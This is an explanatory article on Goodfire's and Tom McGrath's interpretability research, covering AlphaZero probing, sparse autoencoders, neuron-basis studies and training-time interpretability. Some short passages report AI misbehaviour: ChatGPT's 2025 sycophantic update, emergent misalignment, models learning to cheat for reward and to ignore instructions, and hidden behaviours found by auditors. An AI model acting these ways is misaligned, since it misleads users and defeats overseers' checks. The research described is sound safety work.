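# Goodfire's research and Tom McGrath's views on interpretability for AI safety

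## Tom McGrath's work at DeepMind: reading concepts from AlphaZero

Interpretability is the study of what a neural network computes internally. Eric Ho, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath started Goodfire, a San Francisco company, in 2024 to do this research and sell tools based on it. Goodfire states on its website that its mission is to build safe and powerful AI by understanding models, not only by making them bigger.

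McGrath is Goodfire's chief scientist. His PhD was in applied mathematics and statistics. He told the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that he joined the safety team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and began working on interpretability there. He was at DeepMind from 2019 to late 2023, according to the biography he wrote for MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. After leaving, he decided that the field's open question was what interpretability is good for, and that starting a company was the best way to find out. Balsam and Ho had just quit a recruiting startup, planning to do much the same.

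Two of McGrath's DeepMind studies concern AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. He and his colleagues wanted to know whether a network that had never seen a human game would contain human chess ideas. Later they tried to extract ideas that the best human players lacked.

### What is inside the network

AlphaZero combines a neural network that evaluates a position without looking ahead with a search procedure that uses those evaluations to explore possible continuations. The network receives the board as a long list of numbers and processes it through 20 layers. Each layer computes an adjustment to the list, adds it, and passes the result to the next layer. The numbers each layer outputs are called activations. Each layer has 256 activations for each of the 64 squares, or 16,384 in total. After the last layer, the network outputs a probability for every possible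 move and a single number for the expected result of the game.

Each layer's computation depends on the network's parameters, which start out random and change during training by gradient descent. The program starts with no chess knowledge beyond the rules and learns by playing itself. Training takes a batch of 4,096 positions and measures the error, which is how far the network's outputs differ from the moves that the search favoured and from how the games ended. It uses the gradient to find the direction in which changing the parameters reduces the error fastest. It then changes them slightly in that direction and repeats the process with a new batch, a million times in all.

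If we treat the 16,384 activations at one layer as coordinates, each chess position becomes a point in a space with 16,384 dimensions. If positions with an exposed king lie further along some direction in that space than positions with a safe one, that direction is a concept direction. It is itself a list of 16,384 numbers. To find how far along it a position lies, we multiply each activation by the matching number and add up the products, which gives the dot product w·z. Researchers have found such directions in many networks, though networks need not store concepts this way.

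Most of those networks had learned from human data, though, so human concepts inside them were no great surprise. AlphaZero was a harder test.

### Probing for human chess concepts

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) defines a concept as any rule that turns a chess position into a number. The bishop pair concept is 1 if a player has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Mobility, which compares how freely each side's pieces can move, takes a range of values. Many of the rules came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine whose programmers wrote them by hand, and the team coded another 116 for things like forks, pins and pawn structure. They took positions from 100,000 human games, computed the value of every concept for each position, and recorded AlphaZero's activations on the same positions.

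Then they trained probes. A probe is a small model that tries to read one property from a network's activations. Here it is just a weighted sum:

g(z) = w·z + b

where z is the list of activations at one layer, w holds one weight for each activation, and b is a constant. (For yes-or-no concepts, a further function squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1.) Training looks for the w and b that minimise

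(1/N) Σₙ (g(zₙ) − cₙ)² + λ(‖w‖₁ + |b|)

where N is the number of training positions, up to 100,000, and cₙ is the true value of the concept in position n. The squared part is the probe's error. ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of all the weights, ignoring their signs, and λ sets how heavily that sum counts. The cheapest solution therefore leaves most weights at zero, which is what makes the probe sparse. AlphaZero's own parameters stay fixed throughout. Once the probe works, w is a candidate concept direction.

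The probe is kept simple because a powerful one could compute mobility itself from the locations of the pieces, and the result would be wrongly attributed to AlphaZero. A sparse weighted sum can only detect what the network already represents explicitly.

The team trained a separate probe for every concept, at every layer, for many saved versions of the network from different points in training. For concepts with a range of values, they scored each probe on 30,000 positions it hadn't been trained on, using r², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a probe no better than always guessing the average. They could then plot what AlphaZero had learned, when in training, and where in the network. The plots also include two controls. Probes on the raw board show how well a weighted sum predicts a concept without the network, and probes on the untrained network show how well thousands of random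 combinations of the board input predict it.

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, the journal version of the study, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) report that the scores for many concepts stay low in every layer until about step 32,000 of the million. After that, they rise steeply through the early layers and usually level off by layer 10. From step 64,000 on, the r² for Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position is above 0.75 after ten layers. This means that a weighted sum over a small fraction of the activations accounts for more than three quarters of the variation in a handwritten evaluation that AlphaZero had never encountered.

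Some concepts don't follow this pattern. Accuracy on whether the opponent threatens checkmate in one move keeps rising through the whole network, which suggests that some one-move look-ahead happens inside the network and not only in the search. Stockfish's scores for threats and material imbalance become readable early and then fade in later layers. The network may use this information and then drop it, or it may re-encode it in a form that a weighted sum cannot read. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found a similar decline in a different chess network, where accuracy on human concepts fell from up to 85% in early layers to 50–65% in deeper ones. Some concepts in AlphaZero, many of them about pawns, never scored well in any layer. This may be due more to the probe than to AlphaZero, since a board usually holds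 many pawns and the sparsity penalty discourages the probe from tracking them all.

The team fitted another simple model, which used the concept values to predict AlphaZero's estimate of the game's result. Material (the worth of the pieces on the board) and space had detectable weight by training step 2,000. King safety, threats and mobility did so only after step 8,000, and their weights grew substantially only from step 32,000. When the team used piece counts alone, the fitted values of knights, bishops, rooks and queens settled near the ones in beginners' books after about 128,000 steps. AlphaZero learned sensible opening moves quickly between steps 25,000 and 60,000.

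Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the paper, concluded from AlphaZero's games that it learned concepts in much the same order. Before seeing the other results, he looked through games between versions from different stages of training. He judged that the version from step 16,000 had only a crude grasp of material, the one from step 32,000 had a solid grasp, and the later versions differed mainly in how well they handled attacks on the king. Because he was judging play, this is decent corroboration of the results from probing activations.

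AlphaZero's opening play, however, developed differently from that of humans. In the earliest recorded games, people overwhelmingly opened by moving the king's pawn two squares forward, and their first moves became more varied over the next five centuries. AlphaZero started with all 20 first moves about equally likely and narrowed them down. Separate training runs also came to prefer different moves. In one well-known position of the Ruy Lopez opening, two of four runs put around 90% of the probability on the Berlin defence, while the other two put over 85% on the older reply, a pawn move.

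None of this shows that AlphaZero uses the concepts. A probe shows only that its output correlates with the concept on the test positions, and the network may instead contain something that usually accompanies the concept. For example, in all 12 of the study's extreme errors where the probe for Stockfish's evaluation was too favourable to White, Black's queen was open to capture. The probe had apparently picked up on the coming capture, which Stockfish accounts for in its search rather than its evaluation. Information can also be present in the activations without any later layer using it.

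The usual way to test whether a correlation is causal is to change the concept and observe the effect, but McGrath and colleagues point out that this is awkward in chess, where changing one concept can force a change in another. For example, if a queen shields its king from attack, any change to the board that moves the queen out of danger puts the king in check. Editing the activations directly avoids this problem, but the edited activations may be unlike any the network produces, so the later layers' response to them may mean very little.

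### Looking for concepts that people lack

Probing also requires someone to define the concept beforehand, so it can only find what people already know. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts without predefined labels. McGrath was again a co-author.

They started from AlphaZero's search. In any position, the search explores many continuations and settles on one. Schut and colleagues took that preferred line and paired it with a line that the search had rated clearly worse. If some concept motivates the preferred plan, they reasoned, the positions along it should lie further in that concept's direction than the positions at the same depth in the worse line. So they looked for the sparsest vector v that satisfies this:

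minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ for every step t

Here zₜ⁺ is the list of activations after t moves of the preferred line, and zₜ⁻ is the same for the worse line. For plans meant to prevent something, the inequality is reversed.

A small example with invented numbers shows how this works. (Taken literally, a v made entirely of zeros satisfies the constraint, so the example requires the preferred line to come out ahead by at least 1.) Suppose that a layer has only three activations:

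- After one move, the preferred line gives (2, 1, 0) and the worse line (0, 1, 1). The difference is (2, 0, −1).
- After two moves, they give (3, 1, 2) and (1, 2, 2). The difference is (2, −1, 0).

The vectors (0.4, −0.2, −0.2) and (0.5, 0, 0) both work, since each has a dot product of exactly 1 with every difference. The sizes of the entries add up to 0.8 for the first and 0.5 for the second, so the minimisation picks (0.5, 0, 0), which involves a single activation. Now add another bad line, one that leaves the preferred line after the first move and reaches (3, 1, 0) after the second. Its difference from the preferred line is (0, 0, 2), which has a dot product of zero with (0.5, 0, 0), so that vector no longer works. The vector with the smallest total that satisfies all three constraints is (0.75, 0, 0.5). Schut and colleagues added bad lines of this kind because each one rules out vectors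 that fitted the earlier comparisons by accident.

They also used only positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, which favours ideas that the program learned late. They concentrated on layers where activations from AlphaZero's games span more independent directions than activations from grandmasters' games. At layer 19, the activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 directions, compared with 7,857 for the grandmasters' games.

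This produces many vectors, most of them useless or familiar, so the team used two filters. One filter tests whether a concept can be taught. For each vector, the team collected prototypes, which are positions where the preferred line satisfies the constraints. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished one on fewer than 20% of the best moves in such positions, trained it on some of the prototypes, and tested it on the rest. If a vector represents a real concept, training on its prototypes should help with the unseen ones more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games does. This filter removed 97.6% of the vectors.

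The other filter is for novelty. The team tried to rebuild each vector from a limited number of basic directions, taken either from AlphaZero's games or from human games. They kept the vector only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error at every number of directions they allowed, which removed 27.1% of the remaining vectors. A human player may still have had an idea that counts as "novel" by this test, and Schut and colleagues accept that any new chess concept will resemble old ones once somebody describes it in words.

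These vectors are more closely tied to AlphaZero's choices than a probe's weights are, because they come from comparing lines of play that the search rated better with lines it rated worse. This is still a correlation, and Schut and colleagues list the difficulty of establishing causal links between concepts and a model's predictions as a limitation of concept-based methods.

### Teaching the grandmasters

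In the last test, four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each worked on three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept in each round. They tried to solve a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and then tried new ones drawn from the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

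| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first put the bishop elsewhere, provoked Black into pushing a pawn to chase it away, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The purpose of the detour becomes clear several moves later, when White gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight. White would be lost after this exchange if the pawn push hadn't weakened Black's king, but instead stands better. The player who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

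All four players improved, and together they went from 13 correct out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Grandmaster 1 accounts for five of the eleven extra solutions, and grandmaster 4 for one. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. If rises and falls were equally likely, eight or more of the ten changes would go in the same direction about 11% of the time, so the improvement could plausibly be luck.

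The paper describes no control group, such as players who studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions. Without one, it is hard to tell whether the players learned a particular concept or only how to approach this kind of puzzle. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the training may simply have primed the players to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves. They think world champions are less prone to this than weaker players, since they search for such moves anyway, but they don't claim to know the size of the effect. They call the result a proof of concept, which seems right. One player called an idea useful but "not natural", which is a little evidence that the players learned something new, since knowledge that people lack would probably seem unnatural to them. The study also doesn't establish whether any of the four now plays better chess.

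### Deleting parts of a language model

McGrath also worked on language models at DeepMind. His MATS biography lists research on copy suppression, in which one component of a model lowers the score of a word that earlier components would otherwise have copied from the text. It also lists the Hydra effect, which bears on the problem that the probing study left open. When a probe cannot show that a network uses something, the obvious next step is to delete the relevant part and see what stops working.

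McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, tried this on a model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport a certain athlete plays. Each layer adds something to the scores of the possible next words. They measured how much a layer directly adds to the top word's score, and compared that with how far the score falls when the layer's output is replaced with its output on a different prompt. For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller than the layer's direct contribution. It should have been at least as large, because the damage should also spread to later layers. In the worked examples, knocking out one attention layer (the kind that moves information between words) made a later attention layer contribute more, and other late layers, which normally lower the top word's score, lowered it less. These responses were strongest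 in the middle of the network, where together they restored about 70% of the loss.

An earlier explanation was dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so it learns to cope without them. But this model was trained without dropout, so there must be another cause, and McGrath and colleagues offer only conjectures about it. At least for whole layers and factual prompts in this one model, a researcher who sees a small drop after deleting a part cannot tell from the drop alone whether the part did little or did a lot and something else took over.

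## Taking language models apart and steering them

Whole layers are too big to explain, so researchers look for smaller parts, most obviously neurons. In a language model, neurons sit in the MLP layers, which alternate with the attention layers and process each token (a word or part of a word) separately. A neuron computes one number, its activation, from its inputs. It then multiplies a fixed list of numbers by that activation and adds the result to the residual stream, the list of numbers that passes from layer to layer.

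Many neurons seemed to stand for more than one concept, so interpreting a model would take more than labelling its neurons. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The best-known example, in the image-recognition model InceptionV1, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. One neuron in a small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

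For years the leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by letting the concepts overlap. The activations of two neurons are the coordinates of a point in a plane. Three or more concepts can each have a direction in that plane, whereas only two would fit if each concept had its own neuron. The concepts interfere with one another, because moving the point along one direction also moves it partly along the others. With thousands of neurons, the number of nearly perpendicular directions is far larger than the number of neurons, so the interference is small, and it is smaller still if few concepts are active at once.

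### How a sparse autoencoder works

If superposition is right, the concepts lie along directions that cut across the neurons. Researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to find those directions. Goodfire described its version in *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), a study that McGrath led. It came with a research preview built on Llama 3 8B, an open-weight language model from Meta with 8 billion parameters.

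The SAE has two halves. The encoder turns a list of activations x into a list of feature strengths h, and the decoder tries to rebuild x from h:

h = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec h + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list h is much longer than x, with one entry for each feature in the dictionary. Each feature has its own direction, which is a column of W_dec, and the decoder adds up these directions in proportion to the feature strengths. Training minimises

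L = ‖x − x̂‖² + β‖h‖₁

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the sum of the feature strengths. A larger β makes the SAE explain each x with fewer features, at the cost of a worse reconstruction.

In an example with invented numbers, x = (3.1, 4.2), b_dec is zero, and the dictionary has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The third feature tends to be active when the model talks like a pirate.

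- The first two features, at strengths 3.1 and 4.2, rebuild x exactly. The loss is 0 + 7.3β.
- The pirate feature alone, at strength 5, gives (3, 4). The squared error is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05, so the loss is 0.05 + 5β.

If β is 0.1, the totals are 0.73 and 0.55, so training favours the single feature despite its small error. Researchers hope that the description of an activation with the lowest total also matches the model's concepts. The loss doesn't guarantee this, and Goodfire called the picture behind it "still largely an intuition", with limited evidence outside toy models.

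Goodfire trained the SAE on activations from the residual stream at layer 19, recorded while the chat version of Llama 3 8B processed LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Goodfire doesn't state the size of the dictionary. Training on ordinary web text also produced interesting features, but they were less useful in chat. The team guesses that many features that shape a reply's style are active on the special markers that structure a conversation, which web text lacks.

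Features come without names, so Goodfire showed Anthropic's model Claude examples of text that activated each feature, weakly as well as strongly, and asked what they had in common. Goodfire checked the labels by having a language model use them to tell text that activated a feature from text that didn't. In a harder test, the model had to pick the right text out of four, using the ten features with the most similar labels for comparison. Goodfire reports that its labels could distinguish even similar features. The labels were weakest for some of the most important features, because Claude tended to describe the punctuation or marker where a feature was active and miss the information the feature carried.

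Before the release, Goodfire filtered out a significant portion of the harmful features and offered safety researchers access to them on request. It later made SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, lists the 70B SAE.

### Steering with features

In the preview, users steered Llama by changing the strength of a feature. To suggest features, the software took a token the model had produced and computed how much a small increase in each feature would raise that token's score relative to the average token's. It summed these effects over all positions in the text and listed the features with the largest totals. The user then chose a new strength for one of them, and the model generated text with that change in place.

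In the example above, raising the pirate feature from 5 to 8 changes the SAE's reconstruction from (3, 4) to (4.8, 6.4). Goodfire then adds back the original reconstruction error, (0.1, 0.2), to preserve whatever the SAE failed to capture, and passes the result, (4.9, 6.6), to the next layer. This is the same as adding 3 × (0.6, 0.8) to the original x, so steering a feature moves the activations along that feature's direction.

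Users could set a feature to any strength between the highest in Goodfire's labelling data and the negative of that number. If the highest is 10, setting the feature to −10 turns our x into (−5.9, −7.8). The encoder never outputs a negative strength, so ordinary text may never bring the model near this point, and its behaviour there may be weak evidence of how it normally works. Goodfire says it minimized the damage to the model's performance, but it publishes no measurement of that damage at any strength.

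Some features steered the model reliably, while others that looked very similar did almost nothing. Goodfire suspected that those concepts were spread over several layers, so an edit at layer 19 changed only part of each one. Turning a behaviour on usually took one feature, but turning it off often took several, because the dictionary contained near-duplicates. Goodfire also thought that self-repair (the Hydra effect) might be involved.

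Ember, the platform that Goodfire launched in December 2024, also let users find a feature, change its strength and generate output. Goodfire's *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents* describes a later tool that let users edit pictures by changing an image model's activations. In February 2026, Goodfire added a note to its Llama 3 post announcing that it had deprecated the SAE demo and the API, which gave other programs access.

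### Evidence against sparse autoencoders

An SAE reconstructs a model's activations imperfectly, and running the model on the reconstruction in place of its own activations can make its next-token predictions much worse. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq estimated in 2024 that, with the best SAEs of the time, the predictions usually became as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. His estimate was for one SAE at one layer, but tracing a computation through features takes SAEs at many layers, and their errors can add up.

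Common ways of scoring SAEs hide this. Goodfire's fidelity score, for instance, divides the rise in the model's loss (its error in predicting the next token) when the SAE is in place by the rise when the SAE's output is set to zero. If the loss is 1.5 normally, 2.0 with the SAE and 11.5 with zeros, the SAE causes only 5% of the damage that the zeros do. But zeroing a layer wrecks the model, so almost anything looks good by comparison, and Bushnaq points out that going from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than going from 4.5 to 5.0. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, replied that this seemed true, though converting loss into computing power is hard, and that SAEs might still be useful.

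The objection matters more for explanation than for steering, since Goodfire's method adds the error back before the model continues. But the missing part may be important for explaining what a model is computing.

Nanda's team later published negative results on using SAE features for practical downstream tasks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues described the team's move away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks. Under what they call pragmatic interpretability, they choose problems that bear directly on whether advanced AI goes well, and measure progress by experiment. On this view, an SAE is worth using only if it works better than simpler methods for the same job.

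Other researchers split up the network's parameters instead of its activations. Parameter decomposition looks for pieces that add up to the network's parameters, with only a few needed for any one input. Each piece would then be part of the computation that produces the answer, whereas an SAE feature describes the state of one layer. Finding the pieces still requires separate training, and researchers have to choose what that training penalises.

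### Was superposition a misdiagnosis?

The host of Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net* introduced Eric Ho as the founder whose team had "successfully disentangled the mysterious phenomenon of superposition". In October 2026, a Goodfire researcher argued that there had been very little superposition to disentangle.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata re-examines evidence he helped produce. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 where a car feature seemed to spread over several unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature in a spare combination of neurons for later neurons to read. Cammarata now says no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit of the right kind. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier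 to understand* (2026), a news summary of an MIT Technology Review article, he also thinks the famous cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape common to both.

His best evidence is an experiment on InceptionV1, where almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the model with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99–100% of the last layer's neurons became easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had forced the network to overlap its concepts, the retrained model should have been just as hard to interpret, because it had the same number of neurons. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general, while the large ones had many neurons for particular kinds of car. This is good evidence about InceptionV1, but it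 doesn't settle whether the same is true of language models.

For those, Cammarata offers a rough estimate from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two poles. About 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He attributes the difference to better tools and newer models.

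Whether a neuron counts as polysemantic depends on which inputs count as related. Cammarata thinks most apparent polysemanticity is what he calls recursive generalization, where a neuron starts responding to further, related inputs during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" went on to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who had seen only the finished neuron might have called it polysemantic. But a person looking for a link between two inputs can usually find one. Tracking a neuron through training gives better evidence, and so does checking whether a description predicts what the neuron does next. Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis and warns against putting too much confidence in its percentages.

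The essay had many admirers, but other researchers were less impressed. According to the summary of the MIT Technology Review article, Chris Potts of Stanford University thought it was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier, though he has defended the field in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

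### Testing neurons in a modern language model

Potts's complaint is less fair now than it was in October, because Goodfire published a technical study three weeks after the article. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including McGrath and Cammarata, examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Many of its neurons belong to small sub-networks called experts, and a component called the router picks a few experts for each token.

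They first tested whether the model needs all of its active neurons at once. For each token, they kept only the most strongly activated neurons in the chosen experts, 320 out of 4,096 in each layer, and set the other 92.2% to zero. The loss was 2.9% higher than the intact model's on the same text. This suggests that the model's predictions on any one token depend mostly on a small minority of these neurons. The other neurons aren't useless, since a different set is strongest on the next token. It is harder to say whether 2.9% is a small increase because, as Bushnaq pointed out, a modest rise in loss can correspond to a large reduction in computing power.

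Tigges and colleagues also traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped these connections into modes, or distinct jobs. Most neurons had either one mode or one whose effects far outweighed those of the others. The researchers add that some neurons really are polysemantic.

Then they had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions. Given only the description, a judge model could tell whether the neuron would be active in a passage with 95% accuracy "vs random text". That is an easy test for a neuron for Colorado, because most random text has nothing to do with Colorado. A passage about Utah would be a harder test. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, which is difficult with a vague description.

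The last test was simulation. Removing a neuron damages the model's predictions. If the judge guesses the neuron's activations token by token from the description, putting those guesses in the neuron's place should repair some of the damage. The guesses repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired, which is a smaller share of the total. For example, if removal did 10 units of damage and at most 8 could be repaired, the guesses would repair 5.84 units, or 58% of the total. The result applies only where the neuron is strongly active. Tigges and colleagues find that neurons have most of their influence there, but the weaker activations remain largely undescribed.

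### How far the result extends

All the sparsity figures come from one model, so a group posting as inneratom-ai measured 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026). It kept the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and counted how many neurons each model needed per token. Larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total. The table gives the results for dense models, which have no experts and use every neuron on every token.

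| Model family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

This helps explain why Hilton and Cammarata disagree so much. Even if all 286,000 neurons had good labels, the labels alone wouldn't explain how the neurons together produced the next word.

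inneratom-ai also points out that Goodfire left one expert untouched, the one that handles every token. If we include it, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted similar tokens together. The group hasn't checked this in the model Goodfire tested, and warns that the result may not carry over, because the router there depends less on what the token is.

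testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, recalls that one of the field's original aims was to anticipate bad behaviour that nobody has seen yet. Descriptions that do well on ordinary text may not help much with that, because a neuron can have a job that ordinary text rarely calls for. Tigges and colleagues found such a case themselves: their Colorado neuron has a rare second mode for tornadoes.

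Work from outside Goodfire supports part of its case. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features, and using them doesn't require training an SAE. On a standard test of subject–verb agreement, they could control a model's behaviour with about a hundred neurons.

Two studies from Anthropic's fellowship programme also agree in part. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" both when the text concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it concerns who wrote the last of the four Gospels. These inputs are unrelated, but the neuron has the same effect on the output in both cases.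 In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once only about 1% of the time or less. This supports Cammarata's view, though someone monitoring this neuron for signs of hacking would still get false alarms from text about the Gospel's authorship. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of them represented concepts related to the fact.

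The companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), tests whether neurons are useful, which is the question DeepMind's team would ask. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do. Neurons detect harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Because neurons need no such examples, they may be more useful when nobody knows what to look for, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Shone and Dunlap also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to have hidden the knowledge without removing it, and the neurons helped to show how.

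## Using interpretability during training: the safety case and its critics

Most of the work described so far examines a model after training. Goodfire's founders also want to use interpretability to change what training produces, and this is the most disputed part of their argument that interpretability makes AI safer.

Eric Ho made the general case in July 2025, in Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*. His main example is an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter users extravagantly and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's expert testers had noticed before the release that the model felt off, but they couldn't identify what was wrong, and the problem became clear only when users reported it. Ho thinks good debugging tools might have let OpenAI trace the testers' impression to a specific change in the model and find its cause. He also wants tools that fix a fault without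 affecting the rest of the model, and "model diffing", which compares a model before and after training to find changes nobody thought to test for.

Ho is optimistic partly because researchers can read every number in a network and repeat any experiment as often as they like, which biologists can't do with a cell. But being able to read the numbers doesn't mean researchers understand them, and Ho grants that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour interpretability can explain.

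In February 2026, McGrath extended the argument to training in Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. Developers currently train a model, evaluate it, adjust the data or the reward, and train again, hoping that the evaluations catch everything important. He compares this to open-loop control, where a controller acts without measuring the effect, like an oven on a timer. A thermostat makes the oven closed-loop by measuring the temperature and adjusting the heat. Retraining after an evaluation is also a feedback loop, but a very slow one. McGrath wants to measure what a model is learning from each example and correct it during the training run.

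One reason to use interpretability during training is that models can learn things from data that nobody intended. McGrath cites work by Owain Evans's group on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on something narrow, such as bad code, made it behave badly in general. A developer could read all of that data without guessing the result. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, there is no fixed set of data to read beforehand.

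### Learning arithmetic from a pirate

Intentional design is Goodfire's name for using interpretability to choose what a model learns from each training example. In McGrath's illustration, a model trains on text in which someone does arithmetic while talking like a pirate. The model gets better at arithmetic but also learns to talk like a pirate, and McGrath would like it to learn only the arithmetic.

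To see what the text would teach, Goodfire splits the gradient among the features of a sparse autoencoder. The score for feature i is

aᵢ = (1/T) Σₜ hᵢₜ (dᵢ · gₜ)

where T is the number of tokens in the text, dᵢ is the feature's direction, and hᵢₜ is its strength at token t. gₜ is the gradient at that token, which here means the change to the residual stream that would reduce the model's error fastest. A positive score suggests that training on this text would strengthen the feature.

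This example uses invented numbers and a two-token text. The pirate feature from the previous section has direction (0.6, 0.8), and an arithmetic feature has direction (1, 0).

| Token | Gradient | Pirate feature | Arithmetic feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Arr" | (1, 2) | 5 × 2.2 = 11 | 0 × 1 = 0 |
| "seven" | (2, 1) | 1 × 2 = 2 | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| Mean | | 6.5 | 4 |

In each product, the first number is the feature's strength and the second is the dot product of the feature's direction with the gradient. Training on this text would teach the model some arithmetic, but somewhat more pirate speech. In Goodfire's own decomposition, the text also strengthened features for encouraging language and for transitional phrases beginning with "So".

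McGrath calls the method "somewhat hacky". It is only an approximate guide to what the model will learn, because it shows which changes to the activations would help, while training changes the parameters. A feature that is inactive throughout the text also scores zero, even if the gradient points along its direction, so the method could miss a behaviour that training on the text would produce for the first time.

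Because features have labels in ordinary language, software could match a complaint such as "stop talking like a pirate" to the features responsible. McGrath imagines a language model doing this for every example, with a written constitution specifying which lessons to keep. He expects most of the early benefit to come after the main training run, when the model's concepts have largely formed.

McGrath says the obvious way to avoid learning pirate speech, deleting the pirate direction from the gradient, works very poorly. For "Arr", we subtract 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8) from (1, 2) and get (−0.32, 0.24), whose dot product with the pirate direction is zero. But the training text is still full of pirate speech, so the model can still reduce its error by producing more of it, and every new example pushes it the same way. If we block one direction at one layer, training produces the same behaviour through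 another direction or a later layer. The near-duplicate features that made it hard to turn a behaviour off by steering would provide many such alternatives.

He calls this fighting backprop, after backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients, and he thinks gradient descent always wins. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, a March 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he gives inoculation prompting as an example of a better approach. Suppose a model can earn its reward by cheating. If its instructions forbid cheating but it is rewarded for cheating anyway, it learns to ignore instructions. If the instructions allow cheating in this exercise, it can be rewarded for cheating without learning to disobey. McGrath still considers this open-loop control because every example gets the same instruction, whether or not cheating is possible.

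Goodfire says it has algorithms that select lessons without fighting backprop, but neither the essay nor the interview describes them. McGrath told The Cognitive Revolution that Goodfire is withholding the details partly for commercial reasons. He also wants to be able to retreat if the work turns out to be dangerous, which would be difficult if Goodfire had already published everything except the last step. That motive is reasonable, but withholding the details prevents outsiders from checking the central technical claim.

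### Training a model to hallucinate less

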